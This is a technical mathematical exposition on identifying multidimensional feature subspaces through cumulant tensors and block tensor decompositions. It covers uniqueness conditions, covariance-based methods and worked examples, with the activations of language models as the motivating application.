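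$$t \cdot x = \sum_{g=1}^{R} (A_g^\top t) \cdot s_g ,$$

so its fourth cumulant is the sum of their fourth cumulants:

$$\kappa_4(t \cdot x) = \sum_{g=1}^{R} q_g(A_g^\top t), \qquad q_g(w) = \kappa_4(w \cdot s_g) = \sum_{i,j,k,l} (C_g)_{ijkl}\, w_i w_j w_k w_l .$$

Here $C_g$ is the core, the fourth cumulant tensor of $s_g$, and $q_g$ is a quartic in the L numbers $w = A_g^\top t$. Moving t perpendicular to the group's subspace doesn't change w, so it doesn't change the group's term. With L = 1 the quartic is $\lambda_g w^4$, as in the previous section. With L = 2 it has five coefficients, and with L = 3 it has fifteen.

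As a tensor, the term for group g has the entries

$$\sum_{m,n,p,q} (A_g)_{im} (A_g)_{jn} (A_g)_{kp} (A_g)_{lq}\, (C_g)_{mnpq} .$$

When j, k and l are fixed, the fibre along i is $A_g$ times a list of L numbers, so it lies in the group's subspace. The tensor is symmetric, so the same holds for the other three indices, and the multilinear rank is at most (L, L, L, L). It is lower if the fibres of the core don't span all L directions. Garrote-López and Stephenson state the rule behind this for square matrices: multiplying a symmetric tensor by a matrix along every index replaces the variable t in its polynomial with $A^\top t$.

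The same argument applies to cumulants of other orders. The sixth cumulant of x, for example, is a sum of R terms with the same subspaces and with cores of size L in each of six modes, so subspaces found from the fourth cumulant can be checked against the sixth.

### A circle that switches on and off

In the earlier example, a random point on the unit circle had the fourth cumulant $-\tfrac38 |w|^4$. A feature in a language model would more plausibly be absent for most tokens. Let the signal be a uniformly random point on the circle with probability p, and zero otherwise. Its projection onto w is then $|w|\cos\theta$ with probability p. The average of $\cos^2\theta$ is 1/2 and that of $\cos^4\theta$ is 3/8, so the projection has second moment $p|w|^2/2$ and fourth moment $3p|w|^4/8$. The fourth cumulant is the fourth moment minus three times the square of the second:

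$$\kappa_4 = \frac{3p}{8}|w|^4 - 3\left(\frac{p}{2}|w|^2\right)^2 = \frac{3p}{8}(1-2p)\,|w|^4 .$$

The same calculation at order six, with 5/16 for the average of $\cos^6\theta$, gives $\frac{5p}{16}(1 - 9p + 12p^2)\,|w|^6$.

| p | Coefficient of \|w\|⁴ | Fourth cumulant ÷ variance² | Coefficient of \|w\|⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.375 | −1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.078 |
| 0.25 | 0.047 | 3 | −0.039 |
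| 0.05 | 0.017 | 27 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.0037 | 147 | 0.0028 |

At p = 1/2 the fourth cumulant is zero in every direction of the plane, so the source can't be detected at order four, just as the three-valued variable in the first section can't. The source is clearly not Gaussian, since half of the signals are exactly zero and the rest lie on a circle. The plane can still be found from the sixth cumulant, which is zero only near p = 0.136 and p = 0.614.

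The core's sign also changes at p = 1/2. A layer with both a rarely active circle and a nearly always active one has cores of opposite signs, so a method that assumes a common sign, as BIOME does for sixth cumulants, would need modification.

The switch is a special case of a random radius r that is independent of the angle. The fourth cumulant is then $\tfrac38\left(E[r^4] - 2E[r^2]^2\right)|w|^4$. It is zero for any distribution of the radius with $E[r^4] = 2E[r^2]^2$, including that of a round Gaussian in the plane. The angle can also be discrete. Seven equally likely points, evenly spaced on the circle, have the same fourth and sixth cumulants as the full circle, because the averages of cos 2θ, cos 4θ and cos 6θ over the seven angles are zero.

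### Splitting a plane into directions

Recall that the circle's quartic splits into three fourth powers along any directions 60 degrees apart. For unit vectors $b_1, b_2, b_3$ along such directions,

$$|w|^4 = \frac{8}{9}\left[(b_1 \cdot w)^4 + (b_2 \cdot w)^4 + (b_3 \cdot w)^4\right],$$

because $\cos^4\theta = \tfrac38 + \tfrac12\cos 2\theta + \tfrac18\cos 4\theta$, and the two cosine terms cancel when one adds three angles 60 degrees apart. The total is 9/8 wherever the first angle lies.

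Could two directions be enough, or three at other angles? A theorem that Sylvester published in 1851 settles this with linear algebra. Reznick (2010), in *On the length of binary forms*, gives a short proof. Write the quartic as

$$a_0w_1^4 + 4a_1w_1^3w_2 + 6a_2w_1^2w_2^2 + 4a_3w_1w_2^3 + a_4w_2^4 ,$$

and choose r different directions. Let $h = \sum_t c_t w_1^{r-t}w_2^t$ be the polynomial of degree r that vanishes along exactly those directions. The quartic is a combination of fourth powers along them if and only if $\sum_t a_{\ell+t}\,c_t = 0$ for every ℓ from 0 to 4 − r.

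The circle has $(a_0, \dots, a_4) = (1, 0, \tfrac13, 0, 1)$. With r = 2 the equations are $c_0 + c_2/3 = 0$, $c_1/3 = 0$ and $c_0/3 + c_2 = 0$, whose only solution is zero, so two directions never suffice. With r = 3 there are two equations, $c_0 + c_2/3 = 0$ and $c_1/3 + c_3 = 0$, and four unknowns. In polar coordinates the solutions are

$$h = \rho^3\,(c_0 \cos 3\theta - c_3 \sin 3\theta),$$

which vanishes along three lines 60 degrees apart. Every real solution has this form, and every rotation of the three lines occurs.

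Any planar core that needs three real directions has the same problem as circles, because r = 3 leaves two equations in four unknowns and so always gives a continuous family of triples. Reznick also shows that two different splittings of a planar quartic have at least six terms in total, so a splitting into two directions is unique. Some cores need more than three real directions. For example, $w_1^4 - 6w_1^2w_2^2 + w_2^4$ needs four because it factors into four real lines. A program therefore can't assume that every plane yields a fixed number of directions.

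Groups of higher dimension need more directions. A group uniform on a sphere in three dimensions has a core proportional to $|w|^4$, and writing this core takes at least six fourth powers of linear forms. The six axes through opposite corners of an icosahedron give a splitting with exactly six. Rotations leave $|w|^4$ unchanged, so they turn each splitting into another one. *Decompositions of powers of quadrics* (2024) studies minimal splittings of the square of a quadratic form in any number of variables, and *Upper bounds for the rank of powers of quadrics* (2023) bounds the number of terms for every power.

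Adding sensors doesn't help, because the previous section's guarantees assume generic columns and the three directions of a circle group lie in one plane, even in 768 dimensions. With an estimated tensor, sampling noise and the optimizer's starting point determine which three directions the fit returns, and those directions can look like definite findings. Fitting two halves of the data separately would reveal this, since the triples would generally differ while the planes agreed.

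In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis mixed a two-dimensional group of dependent sources with a single source and ran three standard independent component analysis (ICA) algorithms 100 times each. None recovered the original mixing matrix in any run, but two of them, JADE and Extended Infomax, found the right subspaces once their output columns were put in the right order. One can therefore sometimes fit single directions first and group them afterwards. For methods based on covariance matrices, Lahat proved that when the mixing matrix is invertible, fitting a one-dimensional model and then clustering is suboptimal in mean squared error compared with fitting the blocks directly.

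### Conditions for a unique answer

A claim that a set of subspaces is the only possible one needs at least the following.

1. Any two subspaces meet only at zero. If one group occupies the first two coordinates and another the second and third, the term $t_2^4$ can belong to either: $(t_1^2+t_2^2)^2 + (t_2^2+t_3^2)^2$ also equals $[(t_1^2+t_2^2)^2 + t_2^4] + [(t_2^2+t_3^2)^2 - t_2^4]$.
2. No group splits into independent parts. Four independent scalar sources can form two groups of two in three ways, and all three describe x equally well.
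3. The core of every group is nonzero and involves all L directions. The circle with p = 1/2 breaks this condition at order four.
4. Gaussian content is limited. If two groups are standard Gaussians in perpendicular planes of a four-dimensional space, any other pair of perpendicular planes gives the same distribution.

In the example under the first condition, both versions use the same two planes. Only the division of the signal between them changes, so the planes may still be recoverable when the cores aren't. Yang calculated how much freedom a shared subspace leaves for generic third-order tensors. Two blocks of multilinear rank (4, 4, 4) in a 6 × 6 × 6 tensor share a plane along each index, and their decompositions form an eight-dimensional family. The eight dimensions correspond to the entries of a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor on the shared planes, which can move from one block to the other. Generic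 subspaces intersect pairwise only at zero when 2L ≤ d, however many there are. The three planes in four dimensions therefore satisfy the first condition even though the model is overcomplete.

The second condition can be harder to judge by eye than the examples suggest. Four equally likely points at the corners of a square form a pair of one-dimensional sources, although they look like a two-dimensional group, because the coordinates along the sides of the square are two independent coin flips. If both coordinates are also set to zero together at random, the group no longer splits.

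A group can also be dependent while its fourth cumulant splits. Let $s_1$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. When $s_1 = +1$, let $s_2$ be a random sign, and when $s_1 = -1$, let it be zero. The core is then $-2w_1^4 - \tfrac14 w_2^4$, the same as for two independent sources, so an analysis of this tensor alone would give two separate directions. The third cumulant shows the dependence, since $E[s_1s_2^2] = \tfrac12$. If $s_2$ is instead nonzero in only two thirds of the cases in which $s_1 = +1$, the $w_2^4$ term vanishes, and the fourth cumulant contains only one direction of a two-dimensional group. Conditions 2 and 3 therefore have to hold for the statistic used as well as for the distribution.

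On the fourth condition, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) shows that the rotation ambiguity of two Gaussian sources reappears inside any two-dimensional Gaussian block. A change of basis always splits a Gaussian group with L ≥ 2 into independent scalars, so such a group also violates the second condition. Like single sources, non-Gaussian groups can exchange independent Gaussian parts, but this leaves their cores unchanged.

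When the mixing matrix is invertible, these conditions are close to sufficient. Theis calls a group irreducible if no lower-dimensional part of it is independent of the rest. He showed that if x has a finite covariance and no independent Gaussian component, its decomposition into irreducible groups is unique up to their order and a change of basis within each. The theorem doesn't require knowing the group sizes in advance. If there are Gaussian components, he collects them in one subspace, which is also unique, and does not separate them. Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, also proved uniqueness for components that can't be decomposed further, assuming a finite covariance.

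In the overcomplete case, the subtraction argument from the previous section gives a weaker result. Suppose an alternative model produces the same distribution, and the subspace of $A_1$ meets every other subspace, in both models, only at zero. For each of those other subspaces, a shift h perpendicular to it can still move $A_1^\top t$ in any direction, so the argument applies and $s_1$ must be Gaussian. Therefore, if $s_1$ is not Gaussian, any alternative model must contain a subspace that shares at least a line with the subspace of $A_1$. When L = 1, the two subspaces are then equal, but when L = 2, the alternative plane might still be rotated about the shared line, so a proof of uniqueness needs more than the four conditions.

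### Which statistics give which blocks

The same groups produce blocks of different shapes depending on what one measures. The fourth cumulant gives the (L, L, L, L) blocks derived above. Merging its last two indices into one gives a d × d × d² tensor. Its slices are d × d matrices of the form

$$M_{kl} = \sum_{g=1}^{R} A_g D_{g,kl} A_g^\top ,$$

where each $D_{g,kl}$ is a symmetric L × L matrix. In the merged tensor, the group's term has multilinear rank (L, L, m), where m is the number of linearly independent matrices among its $D_{g,kl}$ and is at most L(L+1)/2. For the circle, m = 3.

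Joint block diagonalization means finding one matrix A that brings all the slices to block-diagonal form at once. Theis applied it to matrices built from fourth cumulants, after linearly transforming x to make its covariance the identity. If the sources have identity covariance, this transformation turns an invertible mixing matrix into an orthogonal one. It can't do this in the overcomplete case, because a d × RL matrix with RL > d can't have orthonormal columns. The merged tensor still has the same block terms, but one has to find them without an orthogonal A.

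Merging also discards a constraint. The entries along the merged index are products of entries of $A_g$, but a fit to the merged tensor doesn't enforce this. If the subspaces are unique in the merged tensor, they are unique in the original, but the converse can fail.

Covariance matrices give a third kind of block, provided that there are several of them. Suppose the data come from K conditions, such as segments of a recording or kinds of text, in which the groups change in strength but the subspaces stay fixed. Without noise, the covariance in condition k is

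$$\Sigma_k = \sum_{g=1}^{R} c_{kg}\, A_g S_g A_g^\top ,$$

with $S_g$ a fixed L × L covariance matrix and $c_{kg}$ the strength of group g. Stacking the K matrices gives a d × d × K tensor in which each group contributes the outer product of a rank-L matrix and a vector of K strengths. This is a term of rank (L, L, 1), the simpler type introduced earlier, and the next section gives uniqueness tests for it.

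If the shape of $S_g$ varies between conditions, and not only its strength, the last rank rises above one and can reach L(L+1)/2. Lahat allows this variation for sources that are Gaussian within each time segment. Covariance data have the advantage that the sources can be Gaussian, because the changes between conditions replace the non-Gaussianity that the other approaches rely on.

| Statistic | Array | Term for one group | What it misses |
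|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth cumulant | d × d × d × d | (L, L, L, L) | Groups with a zero core, such as the circle at p = 0.5 |
| Fourth cumulant, two indices merged | d × d × d² | (L, L, m), with m ≤ L(L+1)/2 | The same groups |
| Sixth cumulant | d × d × d × d × d × d | L along each index | The circle at p ≈ 0.136 or 0.614 |
| Covariances in K conditions | d × d × K | (L, L, 1) | The boundary between groups whose strengths stay proportional |

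The last row defines a group differently. If two groups always strengthen and weaken in proportion, their matrices add up to one matrix of rank 2L with a single vector of strengths, so one can't separate the groups using the covariances, even if they are independent. Lahat cites the corresponding result for one-dimensional sources: one can't identify them when their variances are proportional across conditions. Conversely, if the two coordinates of a dependent pair vary in strength separately, the pair gives two terms of rank (1, 1, 1). Covariances and cumulants may therefore give different subspaces even when both calculations are correct.

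For the switched circle, $c_{kg} = p_k/2$ when $S_g$ is the identity, where $p_k$ is the probability that the circle is on in condition $k$. This coefficient is nonzero at $p_k = 1/2$, so a plane that is invisible in the fourth cumulant can appear here, provided that its activity varies between conditions differently from that of other groups.

The same variation causes trouble if one pools the conditions and computes a single fourth cumulant, because groups that are independent within each condition become dependent in the pooled data when their strengths rise and fall together. Suppose two circles are each on 10% of the time in one condition and 30% in another, and the conditions contribute equally many samples. In the pooled data, each circle is on 20% of the time, and its own cumulant $\kappa_{1122}$ is 0.015. The corresponding cross-cumulant between a coordinate of one circle and a coordinate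 of the other is the covariance of their variances across conditions, which is 0.0025 instead of zero. This is a sixth of the within-group value, and more data from the same two conditions will not shrink it.

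## Testing uniqueness with many covariance matrices

Recall that when groups change only in strength across K conditions, the stacked covariance matrices of x split into terms of rank (L, L, 1), one for each group. Writing $E_g = A_g S_g A_g^\top$, the data are

$$\Sigma_k = \sum_{g=1}^{R} c_{kg}\,E_g, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Let Γ be the K × R matrix of strengths $c_{kg}$. If no other R matrices of rank at most L can produce the same data, the covariance matrices determine the column space of each $E_g$, which is the subspace of group g.

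### Groups that fit side by side

If RL = d, the matrix A is square, and for generic subspaces it has an inverse. Two conditions are then enough, because

$$\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2^{-1} = A \begin{pmatrix} \frac{c_{11}}{c_{21}} I_L & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & \frac{c_{1R}}{c_{2R}} I_L \end{pmatrix} A^{-1}.$$

Each group's subspace is an eigenspace of this product. Its eigenvalue is the ratio of the group's two strengths, with multiplicity L, so the calculation also gives the group sizes. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* restates the general theorem that the decomposition is unique if the columns of A are linearly independent and no two columns of Γ are proportional.

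In the overcomplete case A has more columns than rows, so the subspaces can't all be eigenspaces of one matrix.

### De Lathauwer's condition

Kruskal's condition for rank-one decompositions uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest k such that every choice of k columns is linearly independent. De Lathauwer's 2008 theorem extends this to blocks. The partitioned k-rank k′(A) is the largest number such that any k′(A) of the matrices $A_1, \dots, A_R$, placed side by side, have linearly independent columns. For covariance matrices and groups of equal size, the theorem states that Γ is unique, up to the order and scale of its columns, if

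$$k(\Gamma) + 2k'(A) \ge 2R + 2.$$

If Γ also has rank R, the whole decomposition is unique. The factor 2 appears because $E_g$ has the same subspace on both sides. In the general theorem the two sides can differ, and each contributes its own k′.

For example, any three of four generic planes in six dimensions are independent, so k′(A) = 3. With four generic conditions, k(Γ) = 4. The four planes pass the test because 4 + 2·3 = 2·4 + 2, although their eight dimensions exceed the six available. Three planes in four dimensions don't pass, since k′(A) = 2 and 3 + 2·2 is less than 2·3 + 2. This doesn't prove that they are ambiguous, because passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness.

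When generic groups don't fit side by side, k′(A) is d/L rounded down, and K ≥ R generic conditions give k(Γ) = R. The condition then becomes

$$R \le 2\lfloor d/L \rfloor - 2.$$

With d = 768 and L = 2, this allows 766 planes, whose dimensions total 1,532, almost twice the 768 available. The theorem applies to specific matrices, so it covers symmetric blocks unchanged. But it's hard to use on a particular set of estimated planes, because confirming k′(A) = 384 directly for 766 planes would mean checking more than 10²⁰⁰ selections of 384 planes.

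### An exact criterion when there are as many conditions as groups

If Γ has rank R, which requires K ≥ R, the covariance matrices span the same space of matrices as $E_1, \dots, E_R$. Every term of a competing decomposition must lie in that space. The decomposition is therefore unique exactly when the space contains no matrix of rank L or less, apart from multiples of the $E_g$. Sørensen and De Lathauwer (2015), in *Coupled Canonical Polyadic Decompositions and (Coupled) Decompositions*, state this as

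$$\operatorname{rank}\Big(\sum_g w_g E_g\Big) > L \quad \text{for all weights } w \text{ with at least two nonzero entries.}$$

The answer can depend on the shapes of the groups as well as on their planes. Take the three planes from the first section, (a, b, 0, 0), (0, 0, a, b) and (a, b, a, b), and let each carry a circle. Scale the signals so that every $S_g$ is the identity. Then

$$E_1 + E_2 - \tfrac12 E_3 = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} I & -I \\ -I & I \end{pmatrix},$$

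which has rank two and belongs to the plane (a, b, −a, −b). If group 2 is at least as strong as group 1 in every condition, this plane can replace group 1's plane with no negative strengths anywhere. In fact the space contains a rank-two matrix for every plane of the form (αa, αb, βa, βb), so three circles in these planes are not identifiable from covariances.

Now keep the planes but give the pairs (a, b) different covariance matrices:

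$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_3 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A combination of only two groups has rank four, because any two of the planes span the whole space. A combination of all three has rank two only if $w_1w_2S_1S_2 = -w_3(w_1S_1 + w_2S_2)$. This can't happen, because the right-hand side is symmetric and $S_1S_2$ is not. Three conditions therefore determine the three planes.

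### Tests for a particular set of blocks

Checking the exact criterion means solving polynomial equations in the weights. A weaker test, which checks only for alternatives arbitrarily close to $E_g$, needs only linear algebra. Let $P_g$ be the projection onto the complement of group g's subspace. To first order, a small change M keeps the rank of $E_g$ at L only if $P_g M P_g = 0$. If the R − 1 matrices $P_g E_h P_g$ with h ≠ g are linearly independent, no nearby matrix in the space has rank L except multiples of $E_g$.

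For the three circles, $P_1$ keeps only the last two coordinates, where $E_2$ and $E_3$ are both the identity, so the test fails. With $S_2$ in the second example replaced by the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the test passes but uniqueness still fails. Here $E_1 + E_2 - \tfrac23 E_3$ has rank two and belongs to the plane (a, 2b, −2a, −b), which is not close to any of the original three planes.

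A test that needs more computation can also rule out distant alternatives. It extends the linear system that Wang and Seigal use for rank-one matrices, replacing 2 × 2 minors with minors of size L + 1 and products of two weights with products of L + 1 weights. The system has $\binom{R+L}{L+1}$ unknowns and always has R solutions that come from the groups. If every solution is a linear combination of these, the decomposition is unique.

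For unsymmetric terms, the comparison table in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* gives the corresponding size limit, $\binom{d}{L+1}^2 \ge \binom{R+L}{L+1} - R$, and an algorithm based on eigenvalues. One must also verify the rank of a matrix, but the table lists no reported exceptions. With d = 10 and L = 2, the limit is 43 planes. A symmetric matrix has fewer independent minors, 4,950 instead of 14,400, which lowers the limit to 30. With 1,000 planes, the system has 167 million unknowns.

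### From unsymmetric to symmetric blocks

*On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* gives two bounds for generic terms. For groups of equal size, the decomposition is unique if

$$R \le \min\big((d-L)^2,\ K\big).$$

The other bound allows groups of unequal sizes. It requires the total dimension of the groups to be at most min((K − 1)(d − 1), d), and d to be at least the sum of the two largest sizes. For covariance matrices this adds nothing, because it limits the total dimension to d, where the eigenvalue argument already works with two conditions.

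The new results do help when the slices are rectangular. In one example, eight 8 × 50 slices are mixtures of one rank-two matrix and R − 1 rank-one matrices. Earlier theorems guaranteed uniqueness up to R = 8 and computation through eigenvalues up to R = 7. The new results raise these limits to 48 and 39.

The bound (d − L)² doesn't directly apply to covariance matrices. It holds for generic terms $B_g C_g^\top$, with $B_g$ and $C_g$ chosen independently, but a covariance block has the same subspace on both sides. Symmetric blocks have probability zero under this choice, so they could all be exceptions to the theorem.

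The argument below derives a bound for symmetric blocks from the generalized trisecant lemma, a standard result of algebraic geometry, rather than quoting a theorem about blocks. The lemma applies to a set that is defined by polynomial equations, closed under scaling, irreducible (not a union of two smaller such sets), and not contained in a proper linear subspace. If R is at most the codimension of the set, then the only points of the set in the linear span of R generic points of the set are multiples of those R points.

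The symmetric matrices of rank at most L meet these requirements. To find their codimension, write a symmetric matrix near one of rank L as

$$\begin{pmatrix} P & Q \\ Q^\top & T \end{pmatrix},$$

where P is an invertible L × L matrix. The rank stays at L exactly when $T = Q^\top P^{-1} Q$. Since T is a symmetric matrix of size d − L, this amounts to (d − L)(d − L + 1)/2 equations. For generic subspaces, generic shapes and K ≥ R generic conditions, the decomposition is therefore unique whenever

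$$R \le \frac{(d-L)(d-L+1)}{2}.$$

The lemma is stated for complex matrices, but it also holds for real ones. The exceptional choices are zeros of a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere, so they have probability zero among real choices too. This remains true when each $S_g$ must be positive definite, because such matrices form an open set. For unsymmetric matrices, T has (d − L)² free entries, and the same argument gives (d − L)².

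Setting L = 1 gives d(d − 1)/2, the number in Wang and Seigal's threshold. The same number appears in *Generic Uniqueness Conditions for the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition and INDSCAL*, where Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) prove generic uniqueness for rank-one terms with symmetric slices, such as covariance matrices, when 4 ≤ d < R ≤ K and R ≤ d(d − 1)/2. They call it an open question whether a decomposition can be unique among symmetric terms but not among all terms. This can't happen when Γ has rank R, because every linear combination of symmetric matrices is symmetric.

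| d | L | Eigenvalue method | De Lathauwer's condition | Symmetric count | Unsymmetric bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 36 | 64 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 49 |
| 768 | 1 | 768 | 1,534 | 294,528 | 588,289 |
| 768 | 2 | 384 | 766 | 293,761 | 586,756 |
| 768 | 8 | 96 | 190 | 289,180 | 577,600 |

Each entry is the largest number of groups when the subspaces are generic and K ≥ R. For planes in 768 dimensions, the symmetric count is nearly 400 times De Lathauwer's limit.

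The symmetric count is close to the true limit. If R exceeds it by two or more, there are too many matrices $P_g E_h P_g$ for them to be independent, and a generic decomposition then belongs to a continuous family. Requiring valid covariances doesn't restore uniqueness, because positive variances and strengths stay positive after a small change. Between 293,763 and 586,756 planes, the unsymmetric bound would therefore wrongly imply uniqueness for covariance matrices. With exactly one group too many, uniqueness can depend on the data. For four planes in four dimensions, the span contains ten matrices of rank two up to scale, counting complex ones. Four of these are the groups, and the decomposition is unique for real data only if none of the other six is real.

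### Computing the blocks through eigenvalues

The large bounds guarantee uniqueness without giving an algorithm. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* also describes a method that computes the blocks with linear algebra, but it works only slightly beyond RL = d. For a vector f, let M(f) be the K × d matrix whose row k is $f^\top \Sigma_k$. Then

$$M(f) = \sum_{g=1}^{R} \gamma_g\,(E_g f)^\top,$$

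where $\gamma_g$ is column g of Γ. If f is perpendicular to every subspace except that of group g, one term is left, M(f) has rank one, and its columns are proportional to $\gamma_g$. The method finds all such vectors.

1. Set every 2 × 2 minor of M(f) to zero. The minors are quadratic in f, so they give linear equations in the products $f_i f_j$.
2. Reshape the solutions into symmetric d × d matrices. A single change of basis makes all of them block diagonal, with one block for each group, and solving an eigenvalue problem finds this basis. The number of blocks is R.
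3. Use each block to compute the corresponding column of Γ. If Γ has rank R, solve a linear system for the $E_g$.

The sizes of the groups follow from the sizes $n_g$ of the blocks in step 2. For generic subspaces,

$$L_g = n_g + \frac{d - \sum_h n_h}{R-1}.$$

A suitable f exists only if the other R − 1 groups together span fewer than d dimensions. For groups of equal size L, this means (R − 1)L + 1 ≤ d, so the total dimension can exceed d by at most L − 1. Three planes, for example, need at least five dimensions.

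There can be fewer conditions than groups. One example has six groups of sizes 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 in 15 dimensions, with three conditions. Since Γ then has rank three, the method first mixes the conditions so that one group cancels. The five remaining groups have at most 14 dimensions in total, so the two-condition calculation can separate them. The method's requirements concern the ranks of specific matrices, so the example also works with symmetric blocks.

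The paper also tests unsymmetric blocks with noise. In one test, three groups of sizes 2, 3 and 4 shared eight dimensions, again with three conditions. The algorithm was given the number of groups and their total of nine dimensions, and had to find the individual sizes. Over 100 random tensors, chosen to exclude badly conditioned ones, it found the right sizes in 63 cases when the noise power was about 3% of the signal power, in 96 cases at 0.1%, and in all 100 at about 0.03%. The errors in the recovered terms were about the same order as the noise.

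The paper presents the algorithm as a proof of concept. Even with a faster method for the first step, the number of operations grows as d⁶, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for d = 768 before constant factors.

### Fewer conditions than groups

The counts in the table assume at least as many conditions as groups. For one-dimensional sources, Domanov and De Lathauwer also treat the case d ≤ K ≤ R. They prove generic uniqueness for

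$$R \le \frac{2d + 2K + 1 - \sqrt{8d + 8K + 1}}{2}.$$

With d = 768 and K = 1,000, this allows 1,709 sources. De Lathauwer's condition guarantees uniqueness for only 766 planes at the same size. A parameter count would allow up to 116,533 planes, since each plane takes 1,535 numbers for its block and 999 for its strengths, and the 1,000 covariance matrices have about 295 million distinct entries in total.

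Yang tried to turn such a count into a theorem for unsymmetric terms. The starting assumption, in the notation used here, is

$$R\,(2dL - L^2 + K - 1) < d^2K.$$

Given this, Yang claims that a generic decomposition has only finitely many alternatives if $K \ge 2$ and $R \le \binom{d}{L}$. Yang also lists three cases for full uniqueness. When the slices are square, two of these cases limit the total dimension to $d$, so only the third, with exactly two groups, can be overcomplete.

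Both claims are too strong as stated. Two planes in three dimensions with three conditions satisfy the assumption, since 20 is less than 27, but the decomposition isn't unique. For example, if $E_1$ is diagonal with entries 1, 1, 0 and $E_2$ with entries 0, 1, 1, then $E_1 - E_2$ also has rank two and can replace either of them. The same problem arises for any two planes in three dimensions, because the determinant of $w_1E_1 + w_2E_2$ is a cubic polynomial that vanishes at $w_1 = 0$, at $w_2 = 0$ and at a third point. For covariance data, requiring positive variances restores uniqueness, because the extra matrix has one positive and one negative eigenvalue and so can't be a covariance matrix.

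The claim about finitely many alternatives also has a counterexample, in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*. The counterexample is a tensor with two 8 × 7 slices that are mixtures of three matrices of rank three. The terms have 111 parameters and the tensor has 112 entries, so the assumption holds, but the decompositions form a family with at least two free parameters.

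A dimension count confirms this. For each group, some mixture of the two slices cancels that group and leaves a matrix of rank six, whereas every mixture of two random 8 × 7 slices has rank seven. Each of the three drops in rank removes one dimension, so these tensors form a set of at most 109 dimensions, two fewer than the number of parameters. The matrices are therefore not unique, although the strengths of the three groups still are. A parameter count can thus rule out a claim to recover 200,000 planes from 1,000 conditions, but it can't confirm a recovery of 100,000.

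### Combining several tensors

A second set of covariance matrices can make the decomposition unique when the first set alone does not. For example, one could record activation vectors at two layers of a network for the same K kinds of text. Sørensen and De Lathauwer study coupled decompositions of this kind, in which each tensor has its own blocks but all the tensors share the strengths Γ. If Γ has rank R, the joint decomposition is unique exactly when, for every choice of weights with at least two nonzero entries, the combined matrix has rank greater than L in at least one of the tensors.

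The three circles in four dimensions are not identifiable from the first layer alone because $E_1 + E_2 - \tfrac12E_3$ and similar combinations have rank two. They become identifiable if the weights of every such combination give a higher rank at the second layer. Once the second layer has determined Γ, solving a linear system gives the blocks of the first. Other theorems by Sørensen and De Lathauwer allow Γ to have a lower rank. In these, one tensor with a unique decomposition determines Γ, and rank conditions on each tensor then make its blocks unique.

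The trisecant lemma also applies to pairs of matrices, and the counts add, so two layers with 768 dimensions each would allow 587,522 planes, though K ≥ R is still required. The strengths of each group must rise and fall in the same proportion at both layers. A feature that is rescaled between layers by different amounts for different kinds of text would not meet this condition.

### What the covariance approach requires

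Identifying 293,761 planes in this way requires at least 293,761 conditions in which the strengths vary independently. A symmetric 768 × 768 matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, so the covariance matrices would span all but 1,535 dimensions of the space of such matrices. The planes would have to be inferred from which 1,535 dimensions are missing, but sampling errors would make the estimated covariance matrices span those dimensions too.

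Noise with a fixed covariance matrix adds a term of rank up to d that has the same strength in every condition. Subtracting the covariance matrix of one condition from all the others removes this term and keeps the blocks, with strengths $c_{kg} - c_{1g}$. This leaves K − 1 matrices, so K has to be at least R + 1.

The assumption that groups change only in strength is harder to meet. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a unit circle and equally common, the variance is 0.5 in every direction of the plane. In a set of business emails that mention only Monday to Friday, equally often, the variance is 0.62 in one direction and 0.25 in the perpendicular one. The group's covariance has changed shape, so its term no longer has rank (L, L, 1) and the theorems don't apply.

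A change in frequency alone can have the same effect. If a group is active with probability p, and its signal when active has second-moment matrix M and mean μ, its covariance matrix is $pM - p^2\mu\mu^\top$. The shape of this matrix depends on p unless μ = 0 or M is proportional to $\mu\mu^\top$. When all seven days are equally common, the mean is zero, so the circle keeps its shape as days are mentioned more or less often. If only the five working days appear, the mean is nonzero and the shape changes with frequency.

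## Testing uniqueness with a single cumulant tensor

The covariance method reaches its largest counts only when there are as many conditions as groups. The fourth cumulant doesn't need separate conditions, because a single set of samples gives the whole tensor. As a polynomial in t, this tensor is the sum of the quartics $q_g(A_g^\top t)$, where $q_g$ is the core of group g. Algebraic geometers study such sums as decompositions of a polynomial into forms in fewer variables. The tensor determines the subspaces if no other set of R subspaces of dimension L, with any cores, gives the same polynomial.

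### From a parameter count to a theorem

A symmetric fourth-order tensor in d dimensions has $D = \binom{d+3}{4}$ distinct entries. A group takes L(d − L) numbers for the position of its subspace and $\binom{L+3}{4}$ for its core. If the total for all groups exceeds D, every typical tensor has a continuous family of decompositions. Having only finitely many therefore requires

$$R\,N \le D, \qquad N = L(d-L) + \binom{L+3}{4}.$$

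For planes in 768 dimensions, N is 1,537 and the limit is 9,504,900 groups. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the earlier case of five single sources in three sensors shows.

A test that goes beyond counting considers small changes to every subspace and every core. To first order, the changes to the tensor from varying one group's subspace and core form a linear space of dimension N, the group's tangent space. It contains all quartics in the group's L variables and all products of a partial derivative of $q_g$ with a linear form in t. Yang states in general form that if the R tangent spaces of generic groups are linearly independent, a general tensor of this kind has finitely many decompositions, and otherwise it has infinitely many.

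Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, proved independence for a wide class of sums. The terms must come from an irreducible family that is closed under scaling and under a group of linear maps, such as all changes of basis in d dimensions. The space that contains the sums must have no subspace that these maps preserve, apart from zero and the whole space. If the family has dimension N and the space has dimension D, generic tangent spaces are independent whenever

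$$R \le \frac{D}{N} - N.$$

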